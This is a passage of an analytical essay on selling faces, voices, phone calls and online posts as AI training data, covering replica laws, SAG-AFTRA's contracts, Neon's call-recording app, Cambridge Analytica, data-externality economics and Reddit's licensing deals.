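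Too many people are selling their faces to too few buyers. The head of AI production at one film and television company told CCTV that firms mainly want the faces of celebrities and popular short-drama performers. Ordinary faces compete with generated ones. Sanxing, a company that makes AI dramas, says its creators can generate a face, refine it repeatedly and add imperfections until it is recognisable. Li also reports that better image generators have reduced the need for real faces as references. A producer is unlikely to pay 100 yuan for a stranger's face and wait up to a day for an answer if software can generate an equally good one in minutes.

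ActID's founder, Liu Xiao, says the platform gives people a way to be seen by buyers but does not guarantee them an income. With a flat fee like Synthesia's, the company risks paying for a face nobody wants to use, and the actor risks having their face used too much. A seller paid by the video has more control but may earn nothing.

Famous people do better under either system. The actress Qi Wei produces the animated series that stars her avatar, so she can see every script. Wang values her listing because she hopes that storing her portrait with the platform will let it flag unauthorised copies. Beijing's market regulator warned in October that criminals were building avatars from selfies and voices taken from social media.

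### Limits on what a person may sign away

Some legislators have tried to restrict the contract itself, which is close to the middle course that Radin recommended for personal things, a lawful sale on restricted terms. California did this with a 2024 bill known as AB 2602, now California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, and it makes a replica clause unenforceable for new performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, but only if the clause fails on all of these points:

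- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. A producer need not describe uses that fit the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms clearly set out in a document the person signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

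A vague clause is therefore enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it, and a specific one is enforceable even if the actor signed alone. If a clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract still stands.

Coy signed in New York before the cut-off date, but his terms are a useful test of the law. They allowed everything except pornography, alcohol and tobacco, which is not a reasonably specific description of how his replica would be used. A company could still argue that the first condition does not apply, because no one would have hired Coy in person to play a prophet from the future. The law was written with film sets in mind, where a studio might scan an extra and then use the replica on days when it would otherwise have had to employ him. Stock avatars are often used for work that would never have gone to the actor, so it is uncertain how much the law protects actors whose faces are used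 this way.

Dewhirst consulted lawyers and a union. Under Californian law, even the vaguest replica clause would have been valid if a lawyer had also negotiated the terms for him. The law is based on the assumption that vague terms result from weak bargaining and poor advice, which good advisers can fix, but no lawyer in 2021 could have told him which governments would want to use his likeness.

The NO FAKES Act, a proposed US federal law, would go further. According to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult entertainment trade association, the act would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House version, *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026),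 a court would also have to approve licences for minors.

The property right may matter more to avatar actors than the limits on licences. Yeates had a contract with Synthesia but not with the customer who typed the script. The bill would let an actor sue anyone who made an unauthorised replica of him, so if he had licensed his face only for corporate training, he could sue a customer who used it for propaganda. But he would first have to find that customer, and a right enforceable in American courts is of little use against the government of Venezuela or Burkina Faso.

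The ten-year limit would end the perpetual licences that Malchiodi describes but would not affect Synthesia's, which already expire after three years. Brennan and Jaworski would presumably object that the limit stops performers from selling permanent rights for a higher price. Performers would probably lose little, because an avatar's face and clothes date quickly and buyers would pay little for use beyond ten years. An actor who signs a permanent licence at 22 and becomes famous at 35, however, could lose a great deal.

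None of this is law yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to an 18 June announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The last action listed by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June.

### What a union can add

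SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors and broadcasters, made digital replicas a central issue of its 2023 strike against the Hollywood studios. The contract that ended the strike requires producers to give at least 48 hours' notice before making a replica and to obtain informed consent. Some producers had already put broad permission in the fine print of individual contracts. SAG-AFTRA tells members in *AI Basics* that such language is void where it conflicts with the union's agreement, and that a producer who scanned them for an earlier project must ask again before any new use. In 2025 the union negotiated similar notice and consent terms for advertising, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

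SAG-AFTRA's latest film and television contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members ratified it with more than 91% in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its AI terms, several of which address uses an actor cannot foresee.

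The contract lets studios digitally alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A studio might have exploited this by writing new lines after the actor went home and calling them scripted. The 2026 contract prevents this by limiting "scripted" to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. For films that begin shooting from July 2027, studios will also need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

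The contract also requires a producer who uses a replica made by someone else, such as one the actor commissioned herself, to pay her at least the minimum rate for a day performer. She earns residuals too, which are payments for reuse of a production, wherever a human performer would have earned them. Under the previous contract, she had to negotiate the fee alone.

Two other terms protect actors after they sign. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company treats it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations in writing. Studios also may not use a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused to work and the use requires consent. Without that rule, studios could keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

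An actor could hardly have won these terms alone. A studio can replace one actor who objects to a clause, but it cannot easily replace all of them. Lanier and Weyl hoped "data labor unions" would give people who supply data the same advantage. The contract also sets minimum terms, so a desperate member cannot undercut the others by signing away more than they did.

Requiring consent does not remove the pressure on an actor who wants to refuse a replica but needs the work. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer may decline to hire anyone who will not agree to one. The union says producers did this before 2023 too, but less openly, and actors now at least learn of the demand before they reach the set. Under the 2026 contract, a producer who wants to scan an actor must have an "articulable business reason", but need not volunteer it.

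The union's terms also cover only certain kinds of work. Synthesia makes training videos, not films or commercials, and some of its actors are Britons, whom the American union does not represent. Members of Equity, the British actors' union that Dewhirst had consulted, voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning. The vote was indicative, a test of opinion rather than a strike, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026).

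Ultrashort dramas are also largely outside the contract. A Hollywood studio making one today can negotiate rates freely and leave out many of the usual protections. If studios begin making them regularly, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss terms, and if the talks fail it may publish advice for actors who negotiate alone. Sellers on the Chinese platforms have even less bargaining power. Studios made concessions in 2023 because they needed actors back on set, but no production would stop if Wang and the other sellers all delisted their faces.

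Invented faces may also weaken the actors' position. The more fees and permissions a replica requires, the more attractive it becomes to use a "synthetic", a character that looks human but resembles no identifiable person. Under the 2026 contract, producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise have played unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the two sides did not define that phrase. If producers break the commitment, the union can seek damages in arbitration.

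SAG-AFTRA won much less on AI training. If a studio is paid to let an outside company train a publicly available AI system on its films, it must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". This clause gives the actors in those films no right to refuse. In California, *CA AB2602* as introduced also covered clauses that allowed a company to train AI on a person's voice and likeness, but the enacted law covers only replicas. An actor may therefore have a say over a copy of her own face, but not over whether her performances are used to train another company's system to generate faces of people who don't exist.

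## Paid recordings of phone calls and the people on the other end

Someone who sells a recording of a phone call also sells part of another person's conversation. In September 2025 an American startup, Neon Mobile, launched an app called Neon that paid people to make their calls through it. The company planned to sell the recordings to AI companies as training data. Within eight days Neon was the second most popular free app in Apple's US store.

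Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, had worked for a hedge fund and then for a company that sells training data. According to Upfront Ventures' *Neon Mobile*, a profile by one of his investors, he had noticed that many companies profit from people's data without being open about it, asking permission or paying them. He wanted Neon's users to choose to take part, understand how their data would be used and receive a share of the money.

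### What Neon paid and what it took

At launch, Neon paid 15 cents a minute, or 30 cents to each speaker if both had the app, up to $30 a day. Two friends with the app could each earn $18 an hour, well above the American minimum wage. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), an analysis by a security company, quotes a commenter who thought a pair could talk about pretend situations for an hour a day and make $900 a month. At Neon's rates, each of them would earn about $540.

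heise online's *For AI training*, an article from a German technology news site, sets out what Neon got in return. Users gave it an irrevocable, worldwide licence to sell the recordings, perform them in public and make new works from them. The licence was also exclusive, so users could not license recordings of their calls to anyone else. They gave up any claim over what Neon or its customers might produce. Disputes went to arbitration unless the user posted a letter to an address in New York within 30 days.

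Neon's users knew that they were selling recordings and that the buyers would train AI on them. They could not know who the buyers would be, because Neon did not have any yet. It closed its first deal with an AI laboratory in January 2026, so someone who sold a call in September 2025 had agreed to whatever an unknown company might later want to do with it.

### What Neon said about the other speaker

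U.S. federal law lets people record a call if one speaker agrees, but some states, including California, generally require everyone's agreement. Neon therefore recorded only the sound from its user's own phone, unless the person on the other end was also a Neon user.

A recording of one side of a call can reveal a lot about the other speaker. If a woman says "I'm so sorry, when does the chemotherapy start?", the recording discloses her friend's illness. Neon promised to filter out names, numbers and other personal details, but Malwarebytes doubted that it could do this automatically or record only one side of a call. A working filter would protect the friend as long as nobody could link the recording to the woman.

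The legal risk fell largely on the users. According to 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple, lawyers warned that the app might not comply with the stricter state laws and that users could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Under Neon's terms, users were also liable to the company if they used the app where the law forbade it. If consent is a waiver, as Healey argues, the woman who sold her side of the call released Neon from its duties to her but not from its duties to her friend, who had not waived them.

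Paying by the minute also gave people a reason to record whatever they could. Aiello reported in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (2026) that some of the transcripts journalists later saw seemed to be covert recordings of in-person conversations. The people recorded this way were not on a call, so Neon's rule about callers could not protect them.

Recording software that pays nobody raises the same problem. In July 2026 a class action in California accused Granola, which makes an AI note-taking tool, of using the conversations it captures to train AI by default. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports similar suits against its rivals Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai. Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model once training is complete,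 so a person who discovers the recording afterwards has little to ask for.

### The leak and the relaunch

Later that September the technology news site TechCrunch discovered that anyone who installed Neon could access other people's calls. heise online's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything* describes how the app apparently received each transcript, with the web address of the audio file, in a form that any user could read with a network tool. The audio opened in an ordinary browser without a password. By slightly altering an address, TechCrunch's journalists retrieved other users' latest recordings, and they could also see the phone numbers involved and the sums paid. Filtering names out of a recording does little to protect a sick friend if the caller's phone number is stored with it.

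Kiam took the servers offline. He told users that the company was adding "additional layers of security" but did not mention that their calls had been exposed. The news site heise notes that the exposure did not break the contract, because users had given Neon the right to make the recordings public. The people most harmed by the leak may have been those who had signed nothing, such as the friend with cancer or the people recorded in person.

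Kiam later admitted to Aiello that Neon had not done penetration testing, in which specialists attack a company's systems at its request to find weaknesses. He brought in outside experts, who helped review the code line by line, and relaunched the app in early November. In March 2026 Neon announced that it had raised more than $25 million in equity and credit. It had licensed over 400,000 hours of audio to five AI laboratories since January and had begun selling recordings of video calls.

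Neon now says it records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user, and the App Store listing for its rebuilt app advertises pay only for calls with other users. This is an improvement, since the person on the other end now gets a choice and a fee. But how good that choice is depends on what counts as consent. In September 2025 the company warned that people who deleted the app without closing their accounts could still have their calls recorded when other users rang them, so people who thought they had left might still have been supplying training data.

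### 270,000 volunteers and 87 million profiles

A data deal can cover far more people than agreed to it. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality test through a Facebook app for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the app, many of them for a small payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had changed their settings. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for every person who installed it.

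Rosenberg, Confessore and Cadwalladr (2018), in *How Trump Consultants Exploited the Facebook Data of Millions*, reported that Cambridge Analytica had covered costs of more than $800,000. That is about $3 per test-taker and about a cent per profile. The test-takers' consent was poor too. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the app had falsely told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information.

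Besides a list of friends, each test-taker supplied answers to a personality questionnaire and a record of the Facebook pages they had "liked". A model could learn from these pairs which likes tend to go with which personality scores. The app had also collected the friends' likes, and the model used them to estimate scores for the friends, who had not taken the test.

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) had already shown how well this kind of prediction can work. They condensed the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to 100 numbers per person and used those numbers to predict each trait. They repeatedly set aside a tenth of the volunteers, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the traits of those set aside. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the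 time. Its estimates of openness to new experience matched a person's test score nearly as closely as a second sitting of the same test did. Kogan's test-takers correspond to the volunteers used to fit the model, and their friends correspond to those set aside.

Kogan told a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that his scores were unreliable for individuals, and there is little evidence that they decided an election. But even the inaccurate scores were political profiles of people who had never agreed to be profiled. The test-takers' friends had no chance to refuse, because nobody had asked them.

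Facebook has since stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way, but a model trained on paid volunteers can still score anyone whose likes a company obtains by other means. Similarly, if a laboratory used recordings bought through Neon to build software that estimates a caller's mood, an insurer could apply that software to customers who had never heard of Neon.

### Why another person's sale lowers the price

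Malwarebytes summed up Neon's pitch as the old line that "they already know everything about you anyway", so people might as well get paid. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) turned much the same idea into an economic theory of data externalities, the costs or benefits to other people when one person's data reveals something about them. They found that these externalities also reduce what companies have to pay the people who do sell their data.

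Suppose that two brothers, Tom and Will, would each lose $10 if a company knew everything about them, and that either one's data reveals 80% of what there is to know about the other. If Tom expects Will to sell, he expects to lose $8 whatever he does. Selling his own data costs him only another $2, so he accepts $2 for it. Will reasons the same way. A company that gains $5 from knowing everything about each brother pays them $4 in total and makes a $6 profit, while the brothers lose $20 in exchange for that $4.

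Each brother's decision makes sense given what he expects the other to do. But the sale destroys value, because the company gains $10 from information that costs the brothers $20. If their data revealed nothing about each other, each would want $10, and the company would not buy.

The example depends on what the brothers expect. If Tom thought Will would refuse, he would ask for $10, more than the $9 the company would gain from his data, including what it reveals about Will. Where several outcomes are stable, the paper generously assumes that the one best for the company occurs. This assumption matters less if there is a third brother, Sam, who hardly cares about privacy and sells for $1. His data also reveals 80% of the information about each of the others, so Tom has at most $2 left to protect, even if Will refuses. A large population will nearly always include somebody like Sam.

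The paper's model is more general. Each person has some characteristic that a platform wants to know, and these characteristics are correlated across people. Anyone who shares data gives the platform a noisy reading of her own characteristic, and the platform uses all the readings to estimate everyone's. The leaked information about a person is the amount by which the readings reduce the platform's average squared error about her. Each unit of it is worth 1 to the platform and costs her *v*, the value she puts on privacy. The platform knows the correlations and everyone's *v*, and makes offers that people can only take or leave. It therefore pays each seller just enough to cover the extra loss from her own sale:

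price = *v* × (leaked information if she sells − leaked information if she does not, given who else sells)

If two people have the same *v*, their characteristics have a correlation of ρ, and each characteristic and the noise have a variance of 1, the price paid to each is *v*(2 − ρ²)² / [2(4 − ρ²)]. Each receives *v*/2 if their characteristics are uncorrelated but only *v*/6 if they are perfectly correlated, even though the platform then learns more about both of them.

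In this model, selling data benefits society when the seller values her privacy at less than 1 and harms it when she values it at more. The market is efficient if the data of everyone who values privacy at more than 1 is unrelated to anyone else's. If one of these people cares enough about her privacy and resembles someone who sells cheaply, the market leaks too much information. Sometimes people would be better off with no market. Competition between platforms does not fix the problem and may make it worse, because prices are low partly as a result of what other people reveal, not only because there are few buyers. Breaking up the dominant buyers, whom Lanier and Weyl largely blamed for low pay, might therefore raise prices less than they hoped.

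The model also rests on the assumption that being known always harms a person in some way. This assumption fits political profiling better than a voice assistant that learns to understand its owner's accent.

Neon's rates seem to contradict the theory, since the company paid each speaker twice as much when the other one sold too. This is probably because AI laboratories want to learn how people talk to each other, and half a conversation is much less useful for that. The theory predicts the lowest price that sellers will accept, and a buyer may pay more to get better material. The theory fits the friends of Kogan's test-takers better, because nobody had any reason to pay them once the app had their data.

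### Effects that run between people

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations among people whom the data connects. She argues that companies value data mainly because what they learn from some people lets them predict and influence others who share relevant features. The main effects of data are therefore horizontal, but most proposed reforms concern the vertical relation.

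Viljoen thinks two rival schools share this fault. One would treat data as property or labour and have companies pay for it, as Lanier and Weyl propose. The other treats data as an extension of the person and would give individuals more control over it, an outlook close to that of the European Data Protection Supervisor. Paying Kogan's test-takers $100 each would have given them a better share of the proceeds, and explaining the project to them honestly would have respected their choices, but neither would have helped their friends.

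Viljoen argues that one person's consent is not enough to make a use of data legitimate, and is not always necessary. A city in a drought, for instance, may need to know how much water every household uses, and a few refusals could spoil a plan that protects everyone. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data serve the people they affect. These institutions could also forbid a use that every seller had accepted.

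An economist can agree that one person's data affects other people and still think that a corrected price would deal with those effects. One correction is joint consent. If Tom and Will had to agree together, they would ask for at least $20, which would prevent a harmful sale to a company with only $10 to gain. A company that stood to gain $12 from each brother could offer them $22 in total, and all three would be better off.

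A tax could lead the company to the same decisions. If the state charged it $8 for each brother's data, the company would pay $4 to the brothers and $16 in tax, and the $20 total would equal what the brothers lose. They would still receive only $2 each unless the state gave them the tax revenue.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator between users and the platform. It would collect the data, remove whatever the data reveals about people who chose not to share, and pass on the rest. If Will refused, the company would learn nothing about him from Tom's data, so refusing would once again protect his privacy. The mediator would need to know how everyone's data is related, and people would have to trust it with the original data.

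Neon's present rule is a modest form of joint consent. It is practical because a call usually has only two speakers to ask, but it does not cover the people they talk about. If two users spend an hour discussing a sister's drinking, both have agreed and been paid, but she may never learn that the recording exists. Joint consent would also have been impossible for Kogan to obtain from 87 million people, since any one of them might have refused. A vote would avoid that problem, and a community with its own institutions can make a collective decision, as a Māori broadcaster has done about recordings of its language. However, the friends of 270,000 strangers have no shared institution that could decide for them.

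A tax doesn't require anyone to meet, but someone has to set the rate. The $8 in the example relies on knowing that one brother's data reveals 80% about the other, and nobody has comparable figures for phone calls. The harm also depends on what the buyer does later. Recordings of people with a regional accent could help speech software understand others who speak the same way, or help an immigration officer identify them. A tax on the sale would be the same in both cases, although the first use might deserve a subsidy.

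Taxing or restricting particular uses would be more accurate, and it would bring the economist much closer to Viljoen, because some public body would have to decide which uses do harm. Under her approach, though, a majority that decides for everybody may choose badly for a minority. For example, voters might approve a system that scans all calls for signs of fraud, and people who speak an unusual dialect might bear most of its errors. That is a good reason to keep each speaker's right to refuse a recording, even though refusing cannot protect her from what a model learns from everybody else.

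## Reddit's sale of its users' posts

Neon's users chose to sell their own calls, whereas Reddit sells AI companies access to what its users write and gives the users none of the money. Reddit is an American website with more than 100,000 active discussion forums, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), which the company prepared before it first sold shares to the public, reports that the site had over one billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023. In the same document, Steve Huffman, the chief executive, acknowledged, "We did not create these communities. Reddit's users did."

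Reddit is an intermediary, meaning a platform, publisher or employer that licenses material other people made. AI companies buy most of their licensed data from intermediaries, so it matters whether an intermediary's consent can substitute for the writers' consent.

### What the AI companies pay

In January 2024 Reddit signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a summary of the company's filings, notes that Reddit did not name the buyers. The next month Reuters reported that Google would pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit's content, according to 404 Media. Reddit and OpenAI made a deal in May without disclosing the price, but Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts it at $60 million a year as well.

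Reddit includes its licensing income in "other revenue", together with products it sells to users. This category brought in $114.7 million in 2024, $140 million in 2025 and $130 million in the first nine months of 2026. It is small next to advertising, which supplied 94.7% of Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

That imbalance explains why Reddit is no longer sure it wants to keep selling Google access to its posts. Google now answers many searches with AI-written text, so fewer people click through to other sites, and Reddit needs visitors to earn advertising revenue. Google says its AI search tools send substantial traffic across the web. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the Google contract was close to its end and that the two companies were discussing a renewal, while Reddit's leaders had talked privately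 about ending Google's access for AI training. Reddit has reportedly asked for a price that varies and an arrangement that would encourage users of the AI products to contribute to Reddit. At the end of September, Reddit's existing long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, were due to bring in another $62.4 million.

Reddit is also trying to stop companies from taking posts without a licence. It has sued Anthropic and, according to Particle News, the AI search company Perplexity and three others over alleged scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In October 2026 it announced that it would gradually become a site that people mostly use while logged in, partly to keep scrapers out.

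Reddit complains that these companies used the posts without asking or paying. Many of its users could make the same complaint about Reddit, except that they had accepted its user agreement.

### The permission in the user agreement

Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write, but section 5 of the agreement gives the company a broad licence. Redact quotes the version in force since 1 July 2026, which makes the licence "royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". Reddit therefore owes the writer nothing and can grant the same rights to Google. The writer can't cancel the licence, but she may sell the same posts to somebody else, which Neon's exclusive licence did not allow.

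Most of this wording is much older than chatbots. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*, published more than ten years ago, quotes a royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable licence. The explicit mention of AI came later. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing required by Californian law, records that the company added an example of the licence's scope to section 5, taken from its Public Content Policy. The example in today's agreement is AI training. Fortune (2024) dates Reddit's new data policies to May of that year, so users probably learned that the licence covered AI training about four months after Reddit had signed contracts to sell their posts. In February, the US Federal Trade Commission had warned companies that quietly changing their terms in this way could be unfair or deceptive. It also opened an inquiry into Reddit's sales,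 which CorpWatch's *Reddit’s Sale of User Data for AI Training Draws FTC Inquiry* reported just before the share sale.

Someone who joined Reddit in 2012 to talk about cricket accepted the licence, and a court might well enforce it. But consent also has to be specific to a use, and accepting the licence is even weaker as consent to training than Gerald Carter's signature on his contract with Adobe, because Carter was at least negotiating the sale of his pictures.

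Reddit has the legal power to act for its users without any of the duties that usually come with it. Its best defense is that people often let somebody else consent for them, as when an author's agent accepts an offer while the author is on holiday, or SAG-AFTRA's negotiators agree to terms for thousands of actors they have never met. But the agent earns a percentage of what the author earns, so she has a reason to get a good price, and the author can dismiss her. SAG-AFTRA's members vote on the contract. Reddit keeps the whole fee and does not ask its users to approve the buyer.

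Reddit can also point out that its users have had a free service for two decades. The company lost $158.6 million in 2022 and $90.8 million in 2023, so investors were paying for the servers. Users wrote their posts for anyone to read, and AI companies had trained leading models on them before any of those companies paid. When Reddit sued Anthropic, its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, argued that licences let the company protect its users, for instance by making buyers respect a user's decision to delete a post.

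These are good reasons for Reddit to charge AI companies and keep some of the money, but they don't explain why the writers should get none of it. When Reddit went public, it invited users and moderators to buy shares, and Huffman wrote that he wanted "our users to be our owners". But they had to pay like other investors. The company also set aside about 1% of its common stock for community programmes, which is closer to giving something back.

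### Eighty-two cents a year

An average of 73.1 million people visited Reddit each day in the last quarter of 2023. If Reddit had passed on all $60 million from Google, each would have received 82 cents a year.

Sending someone 82 cents could easily cost more than 82 cents. To pay its users, Reddit would also need to know who they were, but it lets them post without giving a real name, which is why some of them can write honestly about their drinking or their marriages. The small sum is also a problem for Lanier and Weyl's hope that payment for data could replace some of the income people lose to AI. Even if a hundred companies each paid Google's price for the posts, the average user would earn $82 a year.

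But the average counts all visitors, including many who write nothing. Only people who log in can post, and Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*, reports that 77.7 million of the site's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026 were logged out. Many logged-in visitors also only read.

The $60 million annual fee comes to about a third of a cent for each of the 17 billion posts and comments. Somebody who had written 20,000 comments would get about $71 a year. This rate would pay the same for a one-word joke as for a careful explanation of how to bleed a radiator. If the most active 1% of daily visitors had written half of what Google was paying for, those 731,000 people would get $41 each. If the most active 0.1% had written half, they would get $410 each, which is enough to be worth sending by bank transfer.

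The low average doesn't show that the posts are worth little, either. Google could easily do without one user's comments but not without everyone's, and only Reddit can bargain over the whole archive.

### Who gets paid in 73 deals

Reddit is not unusual in keeping the money. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 AI data deals that had become public. "Generators" means the people who make the material. News was the largest category, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. The researchers recorded each deal's price, where they could find it, and whether the makers got a share.

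They found a price for only 16 of the 73 deals, worth $677.3 million in total, using the lowest figure where reports gave a range. Six of the 73 mentioned a share for the makers, and only one of those had a public sum attached, $2,500. They conclude that the makers' documented royalties round to zero.

The word "documented" matters because nobody has published what the other five revenue-sharing deals paid. The $2,500 may be a payment per title rather than a total, because it equals an author's half of the $5,000 a title that the publisher HarperCollins negotiated for its books. The news deals also differ from Reddit's because staff reporters have already earned a salary for their articles. The researchers say Reddit had "banked" $203 million by early 2024, but that was the value of contracts it had only just signed.

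Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many deals are private and that their sample leans towards large, American and English-language ones. The sample might miss a small company that pays its contributors well. The survey is good evidence that the best-known sellers rarely promise contributors a share, but much weaker evidence of how much contributors have received.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) also counts public deals and reports a similar result. Of 24 major deals, seven paid the original creators and 17 paid only intermediaries. One exception was the French newspaper Le Monde, whose journalists receive 25% of the revenue because their union was strong enough to demand it.

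Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also explain why AI companies prefer to buy from intermediaries. A buyer has to see data to judge it, and can then keep a copy. It also can't tell from a file whether the seller had the right to sell it. Buying from a large company with lawyers and a reputation reduces both problems, while a single writer's work is too small to be worth negotiating over. An intermediary therefore does something useful for its fee, but so does Le Monde, which gives away a quarter of the money.

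Jia and colleagues want records that trace each item from its maker to the finished model, and payments that depend on how much the item helped. They suggest drawing on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each contributor the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose Ann and Bob have posted the same cure for a noisy boiler, Cleo has posted different advice, and a buyer would pay $6 for each distinct piece of advice. A rule that paid people for what the buyer would lose without them would give Ann and Bob nothing, because if either post were removed, the other would remain. Under the Shapley value, Ann and Bob get $3 each, because each adds $6 in the half of the orders where they come before the other and nothing in the rest. Cleo gets $6.

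Testing every order takes a minute with three people, but nobody can do it with millions of writers and a model that is very expensive to train, so any real scheme would rely on rough estimates. Contributors would also learn to write whatever the formula rewarded. Jia and colleagues, who have not built the system, list both difficulties as open problems and concede that the price of easily replaced material may fall sharply whatever the formula.

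### Selling what employees wrote

AI companies also want the documents and emails that people produce at work, which show how they do their jobs. The sellers include employers and failed companies. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, a notice by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) of a Wired report from November 2026, describes a dispute over such data in which a union has objected. EPIC, an American campaign group, has filed a brief on behalf of flight attendants. Nearly all the data companies claim that no personally identifying information reaches the AI models. EPIC's general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, doubts that anonymising the files can fully remove the privacy risk.

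An employer that sells its staff's emails has a stronger claim to the money than Reddit does. American copyright law generally treats an employer as the author of what its staff write for their jobs, and the staff earned wages for writing it. But those wages pay for work such as a report on delayed baggage, and the same mailbox may hold an employee's request for Thursday off for a biopsy. She could not have refused to use the company's email and kept her job. Deleting her name may not hide her identity if she mentions that she is the only night supervisor at a small airport.

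Bankruptcy makes this worse, because a company that is still trading has some reason to keep its promises to staff, while the person winding up a failed one has to raise money for its creditors. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal details that a company promised to keep private, but this protects only people who were buying something for personal or household use, not employees. The best-known precedent is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Regulators published about half a million emails from its staff during an investigation, and computer scientists have used them ever since. Some former employees later asked for their messages to be removed from the collection.

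A clause in the employment contract would not help much, since a new employee would sign it as readily as a new user accepts Reddit's terms. Unions are better placed, because they can bargain over particular sales, but most American workers do not belong to one.

### How contributors respond

Some contributors have tried to take their work back. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. After it announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protests. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some accounts. The site's rules discourage removing answers that others rely on, and contributors had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. Many of the protesters were angry that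 chatbots rarely name the programmer who worked out a solution.

The protest made news but is weak evidence about contributors in general. Stack Overflow was already shrinking because programmers had begun to ask chatbots instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that the chatbot affected less.

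The economist Christian Peukert and his co-authors have better evidence from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In 2020 Unsplash released a data set of 25,000 pictures for AI research and commercial use. The economists compared photographers whose work was in the data set with those whose work was not, before and after the release. Those in the data set left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures more slowly. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. Unsplash did not choose the pictures at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but comparing them over time removes the effect of any constant difference.

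Reddit's users have mostly stayed. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of subreddits for two days or more to protest new charges for access to the site's data, but Reddit kept the charges. The archive has since grown from 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023 to more than 27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total could have grown even if heavy contributors left, because a new user's joke counts the same as an expert's explanation.

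### Does payment drive out gifts?

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss gave the classic argument that payment can reduce what people give. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970) he compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many blood banks paid. He argued that payment made blood less safe by attracting poor people who had a reason to hide their illnesses, and that it discouraged others from giving at all. Economists call this second effect crowding out. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that a market only adds an option, since anyone can still give blood for free. Titmuss's defenders answered that the option changes the gift, because a donor who used to give something priceless now saves the hospital $50.

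Some experiments support Titmuss. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited people in Gothenburg to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing and 30% when offered 50 kronor, about $7. When the women could pass the 50 kronor on to a children's cancer charity, 53% agreed. Payment made no clear difference to men. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli school pupils door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pupils raised the most, those on a 10% commission raised less, and those on 1% raised the least.

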